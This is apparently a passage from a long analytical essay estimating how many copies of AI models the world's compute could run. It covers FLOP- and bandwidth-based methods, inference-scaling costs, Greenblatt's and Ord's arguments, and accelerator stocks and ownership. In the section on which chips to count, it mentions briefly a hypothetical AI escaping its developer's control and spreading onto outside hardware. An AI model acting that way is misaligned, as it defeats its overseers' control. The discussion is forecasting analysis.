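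OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for roughly 100,000 brains if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than the 7 million workers it estimates with its own method, but 7 million is 70 times 100,000.

Even a factor of 70 overstates the difference, because the brain method counts workers who run around the clock, while Epoch AI's digital workers have eight-hour days. The same chips could supply about 350,000 eight-hour days of brain-equivalent computation each day, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20. With the thinking-speed conversion, which gave 80 million workers, the gap would be a factor of about 230.

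The gap exists because language models generate text with much less arithmetic than the brain method's estimate. At Epoch AI's thinking speed of 8.4 tokens a second, GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain method's 10^15 FLOP/s. The METR conversion narrows the gap because it includes the extra tokens the model needs to do the same work as a person.

The brain method is most useful for a hypothetical system whose design nobody knows yet. For existing language models, developers can measure compute per token directly, and the remaining uncertainty is how much work a model does per token. At the brain method's 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, the 2030 training cluster would support 23 million copies. This is close to two of the table's results for 2030, but only by coincidence, because those results rest on assumptions about model size that are unrelated to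 brains.

### Dividing by memory bandwidth

The methods so far all count arithmetic, but memory bandwidth usually limits how fast chips generate text. Dean therefore measures the hardware in AI 2027 by its memory bandwidth, in units of 3.6 TB/s, a rounded figure for an average H100. Dean's hypothetical inference chip counts as 100 H100s in arithmetic but 200 in bandwidth. In the scenario, the leading developer devotes 6 percent of its hardware, about 400,000 H100e, to automating its own research in early 2027. This hardware runs the 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second described earlier.

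By the last quarter of 2027, the research budget has grown to 1 million H100e, enough to run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies at 500 words a second each by the end of the year, which would be 2.6 times as many tokens in total. Dean does not explain the difference.

Counting only bandwidth can overstate the number of copies, because the chips may not be able to do arithmetic fast enough to match. Dean's model has roughly 10 trillion active parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP. In the setting with the most copies, each chip serves 440 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 19,800 tokens a second in total. That requires 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is twice the chip's 8-bit peak and about equal to its 4-bit peak, if it can calculate in 4 bits. The average setting in early 2027 requires nearly as much.

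Real systems reach a small fraction of peak performance. At 30 percent of the 8-bit peak, the chips would produce about a sixth of the tokens Dean assumes in the average setting, so about 50,000 copies instead of 300,000 could run at 230 tokens a second in early 2027. The scenario's numbers would be easier to reach if the 10 trillion parameters belonged to a mixture-of-experts model with far fewer active parameters. Dean treats them as "dense-equivalent" but does not say how much arithmetic such a model would need.

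### The estimates on one scale

To make the estimates comparable, the table gives the number of copies per 1,000 H100e, first at the speed each estimate assumes and then at 40 tokens a second, about the speed of a typical commercial service. The second number assumes the same total output as the first.

The conversion for Davidson and Karnofsky, who start from training computation, uses Dean's 30 percent training utilisation, or 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100e. The row for Carlsmith uses Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, which works out to 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. 01.me assumes that a server of eight H200s produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and 1,500 on average, enough for 15 workers at 100 tokens a second each.

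| Estimate | Speed of each copy | Copies per 1,000 H100e | Copies at 40 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 10 tokens/s | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Todd, GPT-4 | 10 tokens/s | 26,000 | 6,400 |
| Token output, Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 10 tokens/s | 46,000 | 11,500 |
| Digital workers, Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 94 tokens/s for 8 hours a day | 14,600 | 11,500 |
| 01.me, 2026 frontier models | 100 tokens/s | 1,900 | 4,700 |
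| Dean, early 2027 | 230 tokens/s | 750 | 4,300 |
| Example model, hundreds of H100s | 42 tokens/s | 7,900 | 8,300 |
| Example model, 16 H100s | 42 tokens/s | 1,750 | 1,800 |
| Karnofsky, 10^14 FLOP/s per copy | Human speed | 3,000 | – |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate, 10^15 FLOP/s per copy | Human speed | 240 | – |

Epoch AI divides 19 trillion tokens a day among 7 million digital workers, so each one gets 2.7 million tokens per eight-hour day, or 94 tokens a second. Three shifts of workers can share the same chips, so Epoch AI's count is three times the number of copies running at any moment. 01.me also assumes a 40-hour week for its digital employees but counts them as if they all worked at once. Running shifts around the clock would roughly quadruple its count, if the work could wait for nights and weekends.

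Differences in speed explain most of the spread between the token-based estimates. The estimates in the third column range from 750 to 46,000, but at 40 tokens a second, all except the one for 16 chips fall between 4,300 and 11,500. The agreement is partly luck. Dean's model needs 20 times as much arithmetic per token as Davidson's, but Dean's figures are based on bandwidth alone, which offsets the difference.

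The two rows for the example model differ only in cluster size, which matters because 16 H100s have little memory left after the weights. Context length matters even more. With contexts of 1,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the example model could produce 12,600 tokens a second per H100, enough for 315,000 copies at 40 tokens a second on 1,000 chips. Of the other estimates, only Dean's includes a context length, which is 20,000 tokens.

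The brain-based rows show fewer copies because they are based on much higher estimates of the compute each copy needs. Davidson estimates that GPT-4 needs 10^13 FLOP/s to generate 10 tokens a second, which is a tenth of Karnofsky's figure per copy and a hundredth of Carlsmith's. That tenfold difference fully explains why Davidson gets 30,000 copies and Karnofsky gets 3,000.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by around 2027 developers could reuse the chips that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, or 84 tokens a second, a million copies would need roughly 180,000 to 490,000 H100e, based on the range in the last column. That is well within the size of clusters that Dean expects by 2027. At 100 times human speed, each copy would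 need to generate 840 tokens a second. Ordinary GPU services run large models far more slowly, and the systems that come closest use far more hardware per token.

### Agents running in 2026

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000.

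Based on the estimates in the table, 30,000 agents each generating 40 tokens a second without pause would need about 2,600 to 7,000 H100e. A model several times larger than those in the table would need several times as many chips. But Dean estimated that Anthropic already had access to 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so the agents probably use a small part of its hardware.

Most agents also spend part of their time waiting for programs and experiments to finish. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. An agent writing continuously at 40 tokens a second would produce 3,200 tokens in that time, which is a lot for one step in a coding task.

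The count covers one platform at one company and leaves out everything Anthropic's customers run. It is a tenth of the number of copies Dean expects the leading developer to use for research in early 2027, and those copies would run several times faster than today's standard services. The hardware could support far more agents than Anthropic uses on this platform. Other limits probably matter more now, such as how much work people can assign and check, and how much computing power the agents' experiments take. Dean similarly assumes that the share of computing power the leading developer spends on experiments will rise from 14 percent in the first quarter of 2027 to 35 percent in the last.

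### Which chips to count

The training-cluster method assumes that the developer runs its model on its own chips. Byrnes objects that once a human-level system exists, this will hold for a few months at most, and that the useful number is how many copies the whole world's hardware could run. He thinks the system would spread beyond one cluster if its weights leaked, it escaped its developer's control, competitors built an equivalent, or the developer earned enough from each chip to outbid other customers for rented computing power. He would therefore divide all the world's computing power, including personal computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s.

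The argument for counting only one cluster is that several barriers could limit this spread. Competing companies would bid for the same chips, governments might forbid a developer to run a sensitive model on hardware it does not control, and long-term contracts already commit much of the rental supply. A developer would also need time to find buyers for the output before it could outbid other customers. An early human-level system might be too limited to escape. Probably only two or three companies or countries would be near the frontier, so counting them all would only double or triple the number of copies.

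Byrnes's answer on competition is convincing, because if two companies with human-level systems bid against each other for a data centre, its chips will run one of those systems whoever wins. Contracts and government restrictions are stronger reasons to expect a delay, since they can keep chips in other uses regardless of price. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. One cluster is the right budget for estimating what a developer could do in the first weeks or months, and the world's hardware is the right budget for later periods.

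Counting the whole world's AI hardware instead of one leading company's may change the result less than it seems. Dean expects the largest two or three companies to each have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI hardware by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10 percent in early 2025. If so, the world's hardware would support only five to seven times as many copies as the hardware of one of those companies. The difference from a single training cluster would be larger, because a training run uses only part of a company's chips.

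## Hard tasks take more computation and leave fewer copies

Harder tasks take more tokens. Operators can often get a better answer from the same model by using 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much computation. The chips that do this extra work can't run other copies in the meantime. Estimates based on ordinary tasks may therefore greatly overstate how many copies a developer can run at its model's best performance.

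### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to spend more computation on a hard task is to let the model write out more reasoning before it answers. The chip time this takes grows faster than the number of tokens, because the chips reread a longer cache for every new token, and batching can't reduce that reading. With the example model's cache of 100 KB per token, a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long requires about 5 TB of cache reading, or 1.5 seconds of an H100's time. A chain of 100,000 tokens requires 500 TB, or two and a half minutes.

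An operator can also run the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 10 percent success rate, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance. Real gains are usually smaller because the model cannot solve some problems however many times it tries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight different problems. If each run had had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, the two together would have solved about 11 on average.

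Repeated attempts at a task can take a lot of money. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of about $3,000 per task when OpenAI ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described a model that wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for one task. That is tens of millions of tokens, far more than fit in one context, so the text probably came from many separate attempts.

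Making many attempts at a task helps only if something can pick out the right one. A program can run tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, so an agent can keep trying until its answer passes. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects extra computation to help most on tasks where people can verify the solution objectively, and on tasks that take people a long time.

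Operators can also set up a team of agents, in which one divides the work and others solve or check parts of it. Each agent has its own context and uses tokens to read what the others wrote. The software that organises a model's calls in this way is called a harness, and a demanding one can multiply the cost. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, compared a harness called ProofCouncil with direct use of its underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, about 52 times the $36 that Astra alone cost to solve seven. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none, so heavy spending did not make up for a weaker model.

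### Dividing by the cost of finished work

Epoch AI's conversion from tokens to workers amounts to this formula:

human-equivalents = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed to finish one person's daily work

The divisor includes failed attempts, so if an attempt uses 1 million tokens and one in ten succeeds, a finished task takes 10 million.

The lowest token rate in the table is GPT-5's 0.8 to 8 million tokens per human working day on METR's tasks, and the other two rates are 10 and 100 times that. The rows for the example model assume 100,000 tokens of context per copy.

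| Hardware | Tokens a day | Human-equivalents at GPT-5's rate | 10 times the tokens | 100 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 16 H100s | 100 million | 13–130 | 1–13 | 0.1–1.3 |
| Example model, 1,000 H100s | 29 billion | 3,600–36,000 | 360–3,600 | 36–360 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 19 trillion | 2.4–24 million | 240,000–2.4 million | 24,000–240,000 |

If a task takes 100 times as many tokens, the smallest practical H100 cluster for the 8-bit example model does at most about as much work as one person. The number of copies falls further if the extra tokens go into longer contexts rather than parallel attempts, because parallel attempts can share the original task's cache.

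### Greenblatt's argument that the first expert-level systems may be few

Karnofsky's and Davidson's estimates suggest that there would be millions of copies of the first AI systems able to outdo human experts. In late 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that this may be wrong if such systems get part of their ability from heavy computation on each task. The first ones could then be scarce and expensive.

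Greenblatt illustrated this with a rough calculation. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If its spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. He assumed that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI system to match one costs ten times as much, or $3,000. That budget would run 5,000 copies at once. Each could work about four times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 20,000 experts. The total would be 200,000 if the system cost the same per hour as a person, and 2,000 if it cost 100 times as much.

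Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last. He estimates that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was about as capable overall as GPT-4 at a hundredth of the cost, roughly a year and a half later, which is a 20-fold improvement a year. He expects faster progress once AI systems do much of the research, partly because methods that use a lot of inference are probably wasteful at first. A 50-fold improvement in one year would turn 20,000 human-equivalents into a million. In reply to a reader, he said that the shortage might last three months or less.

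He thinks even a short period would matter, because once expert-level work is cheap, the developer could spend the same money on a few systems far more capable than human experts. A society with plenty of expert-level AI labour might therefore have to deal with scarce superhuman systems at about the same time.

However, Greenblatt points out that a developer able to run 20,000 top-level copies might get more done with a much larger number of weaker copies, or with faster ones. The number of copies actually running would then be a poor measure of the shortage of top-level copies.

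### Ord's argument about governance

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025, revised October 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of copies and works out what it would mean for governments. Ord starts from the premise that developers were getting smaller practical gains from larger training runs and were turning to inference instead. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that using ten times more computation for inference can improve performance as much as using three to ten times more for training, though this trade works only over a few orders of magnitude.

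If developers use 100 times as much inference to deploy a model, the same chips run a hundredth as many copies. Ord adds that one could equally describe the copies as running 100 times slower. A new model could take on only 1 percent as many tasks on its first day as an equally capable model that needed no extra inference. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. In that case, policymakers and safety researchers could study them before they changed the economy.

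Ord also expects stolen model weights to lose some of their value, since a thief who wanted to use the model at scale would still have to pay for inference. Openly published weights would matter less for the same reason. But someone who needs only a few answers, such as information that would help in making a weapon, could afford to spend heavily on each one, so more models would become dangerous in that person's hands.

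Rules based on training computation would also work less well. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but a model below that threshold could perform like one above it if given enough computation for inference.

All of this assumes that the extra inference takes place when customers use the model. Developers can also use it in training, by letting a model work on problems for a long time and then using distillation to teach the next model to reach similar answers with less computation. Ord considers the effects of using inference this way much less clear, and it could again make it possible to run many copies on the same hardware. The disagreement with the earlier estimates therefore depends on how quickly developers can reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance.

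### What it cost to solve open mathematics problems

The best public record of spending on very hard tasks comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. Paul Erdős posed most of them, and Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

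GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models settled none. Counting the failures, each solution cost roughly $10,000. Astra's run cost more than the budget suggests, because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and the researchers used those of an older model. At the true prices, each failed attempt cost $545 to $572, and the whole run cost about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices.

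They then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. It settled five conjectures in total.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, so about 98 percent of the money went to failed ones. Astra solved two conjectures on every attempt, while about three attempts at each of 56 others all failed. More spending led to solutions for three more, but the model's ability was the limit for most of the list.

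These figures don't support Greenblatt's assumption that the first expert-level work will cost ten times as much as an expert's. At his rate of $300 an hour, $10,000 pays for 33 hours of an expert's time and $44,000 for less than four working weeks. A mathematician would probably need much longer to settle one of these conjectures. The comparison favours AI, however, because proofs are easy to check and the model could give up on 63 of the 68 conjectures. Greenblatt's calculation is about systems that can replace top experts at everything they do.

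Reports by the AI companies are harder to use because they usually count only the money or computation spent on successes. In August 2026, OpenAI said that each of ten new mathematical results cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In October, OpenAI published results from a stronger, unreleased model. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved 372 problems out of about 4,000. If the failures took as much computation as the successes, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours of such thinking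 per solution. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with a proof that software could check, so the number of solutions may still fall.

### How quickly the extra cost fades

Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of AI performance between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. For a fixed score, the cost fell about five- to tenfold a year on tests of science knowledge and mathematics. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so new abilities seem to get cheaper faster than old ones. The cost fell at a similar rate on a software engineering test, but there were too few data to rule out no change.

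Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the price of the best score rises tenfold. The estimate of this increase is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so the exact rate is very uncertain.

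Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and competition between providers, neither of which lets an existing chip run more copies. After removing these effects, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year, which is the most relevant rate for a fixed stock of hardware. The table shows how long costs that start 10 or 100 times too high would take to fall to the required level at each rate.

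| Fall in cost per year | Basis | Time to offset 10 times | Time to offset 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Better algorithms only | 25 months | 50 months |
| 5- to 10-fold | Price of a fixed score | 12–17 months | 24–34 months |
| 31-fold | Price of the highest scores on the science test | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50-fold | Greenblatt's assumption | 7 months | 14 months |

None of these rates is fast enough to cut costs tenfold in three months, so Greenblatt's shortest estimate depends on a large acceleration of AI research or one unusually good new model.

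New models sometimes bring sudden improvements. OpenAI's model solved two more problems in First Proof's third test than in its second, while the cost of using it directly fell from $117 to $36. The two tests used different problems, so the comparison is rough. Progress on the Erdős conjectures also jumped. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, compared with the five that Astra had solved by early September. Many of the new solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Nobody outside the company knows what those proofs cost, but the three-hour average suggests that the newer model didn't need an enormous budget for most of its results.

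Growth in the number of chips also shortens any period when copies are scarce. Greenblatt estimates that AI computing power grows four to five times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would increase the number of copies at a given level of performance 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, his 20,000 human-equivalents would become a million in about a year and a half.

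## The world's stock of AI accelerators

By mid-2026, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with the combined arithmetic speed of about 31 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the total was equivalent to about 12 million H100s by mid-2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026) and grew 2.6-fold over the next year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

Two smaller totals are quoted more often. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e, and in May the newsletter on frontier labs gave about 20 million. The May figure covers sales up to the end of 2025, while the January one probably stops around October 2025, where Epoch AI's Nvidia data ended at the time, so the difference does not represent sales between January and May. The chips in the January total would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load,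 about twice the average consumption of New York City. Data centres need roughly twice as much power as the chips inside them.

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That average includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales of new computing power were growing about sixfold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that those sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Recent sales make up most of the stock, so its growth has slowed towards the same rate. At 2.6-fold a year, the stock doubles in just under nine months.

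### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia accounts for most of the stock, with over 13 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. It reports revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates sales by splitting Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware between chip models, based on the company's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. For 2025 it assumes prices of $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200.

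Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are about 8 percent above and 15 percent below Huang's figures. The model may therefore have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

The other companies disclose less. Google designs its TPUs and buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI infers the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what each one costs to make. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

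Amazon's chips show how far such estimates can be off. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* at first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon then disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the error was 0.4 to 1 million H100e, or 2 to 5 percent of a stock of 20 million. For most individual chip types and quarters, Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

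The last step is to convert to H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this using peak 8-bit rates, which makes Google's seventh-generation TPU about 2.3 H100e and a GB200 about 2.5.

### Retired chips and chips still in boxes

Epoch AI adds up sales without subtracting chips that have worn out or been switched off. It assumes that an accelerator lasts three to six years, so some of the oldest are probably no longer in use, but they make up a small part of the total. The stock tripled in 2025, and the chips sold that year had 2.7 times the combined computing power of those sold in 2024, which implies that chips sold before 2024 account for only about 1.7 million H100e. Dean's estimate for the end of 2023 is higher, at 4 million. Scrapping all the chips sold before 2024 would reduce the mid-2026 total by 5 to 13 percent.

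The delay between sale and use matters more. Nvidia and the other vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Someone then has to build, ship and install the servers. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

Because the stock is growing so fast, even a short delay between sale and use means that a large share of it is not yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the average delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. With the same delays, roughly 25 million or 20 million would be running in mid-2026. Epoch AI also leaves out finished chips that vendors have not yet sold, but these are not in use.

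### Why H100e misstates inference

A stock's H100e total is a poor guide to how many copies of a model it can serve, because bandwidth usually limits decoding. Epoch AI warns that the conversion to H100e is most accurate for training.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes it as a comparison that includes memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the stock's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while its peak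 FLOP/s grew 2.6-fold.

Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the index, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Blackwell chips supplied about 50 percent of the stock's FLOP/s in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its inference capacity. Per H100e, they therefore had about 2.7 times the inference capacity of the other chips.

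A GB300 reads memory at 8 TB/s, or 3.2 TB/s per H100e, slightly less than an H100's 3.35, so memory bandwidth does not explain its advantage over the H100. The index also counts larger memory, the fast links that join 72 chips in a rack, and 4-bit arithmetic, which older Nvidia chips lack. It does not account for how well the software works. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

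Context length affects the stock's output even more than the choice of chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the stock, could produce if they all ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The calculation allows for speculative decoding and requires at least 35 tokens a second for each user. Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to match 111 test runs, which implied that the chips reach about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth.

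| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Output of all GB200s and GB300s, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

With inputs 16 times as long, the chips' output falls to one-fortieth. If each copy generates 40 tokens a second, the same chips could run from 12.5 million to 500 million copies, depending on input length.

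### Chips that the count leaves out

Epoch AI counts accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. It omits Nvidia's gaming GPUs and self-driving car chips. It also omits the accelerators that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are made in much smaller numbers than Google's and Amazon's. The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others.

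The number of older data-centre chips is the easiest to estimate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s, or 47,000 H100e, in February and March 2022. If it had sold them at that rate since the A100's launch in mid-2020, the count would be missing less than 0.5 million H100e, or about 2 percent of 20 million. The true figure is probably lower, because sales were growing.

Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU from 2023, also has no entry of its own. One analyst expected $2 to 3 billion of L40 sales in 2023, compared with $39 billion for all of Nvidia's AI computing hardware in roughly the same year. Epoch AI doesn't subtract this money from Nvidia's revenue, so its model counts it as H100 sales, and the total may be slightly too high.

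Gaming GPUs are the largest gap, and Epoch AI gives no estimate of their computing power. Since 2024, Nvidia has earned less than a fifth of its revenue from gaming GPUs and everything else it sells outside data centres. Gaming GPUs could make up a larger share of computing power, because they usually cost much less than data-centre chips for the same arithmetic speed. But each has little memory, so most are useless to an operator who needs to hold a terabyte of weights.

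### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e.

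All of these companies except Meta rent out part of what they own. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and that the share is growing.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's stock, or about 1 million H100e. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of this computing power, at least by rated FLOP/s. The estimate excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

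Smuggling alone would not move much of the world's stock to China. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade records for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia. At about $35,000 per GPU, a typical price for H100s in complete servers, $3 billion would buy about 86,000 chips, or less than half a percent of the world's stock.

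Dean's estimate of China's share is much higher. Dean estimates that the four largest Chinese technology companies had 9 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2024, and that China used 14 percent. The 14 percent includes half of the chips in the "rest of the world" category, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore, which Dean assumes Chinese companies rent or smuggle. Even with smuggled chips added, Epoch AI's total for China would be well below Dean's, so the two estimates differ mainly in how many chips Chinese companies bought and how many they use abroad.

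### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI. The last column is calculated assuming that 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were running.

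| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), including each chip's share of the server and other equipment, an H100 uses about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090 watts. At those rates, 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100e if OpenAI had only H100s and 2.3 million if it had only GB200s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million by assuming that OpenAI's chips match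 the mix Nvidia has sold over the years. It also estimates 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller share than the memo does. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or pays less for chips from Amazon and Google. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and a second site in Mississippi probably serves Anthropic too, so a total of around a million H100e is plausible.

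Anthropic's computing power also grew faster than earlier estimates suggested. Epoch AI now estimates that the company had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 (interval 145,000 to 298,000), well below Dean's estimate of 360,000.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 percent of the running chips if chips entered use one quarter after sale, and about half if they took two quarters. The rest serve smaller developers and people who run open-weight models, as well as image generation, robotics, biology, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social networks.

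OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of the world's stock are growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies together held 20 percent of the stock and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, their combined share would double in two and a half years.

The world's AI accelerators probably had little spare capacity in 2026. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year. It estimates, using rough proxies, that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. It estimates that the number of tokens the stock can produce, for a model of fixed size, is growing 3.4-fold a year.

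### The forecast of 100 million by the end of 2027

In April 2025 Dean forecast that the world would have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. Dean based the forecast on how fast manufacturers could expand, and assumed that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit growth in the total area of AI chips they make to 1.65-fold a year. Dean also assumed that performance per unit of area would grow 1.35-fold a year. Dean's definition of an H100e gives nearly the same values as Epoch AI's for most chips, but excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance.

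The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's figures for chips sold. The last two rows extend Epoch's figures, assuming that quarterly sales, about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Date | Dean's forecast | Chips sold, from Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
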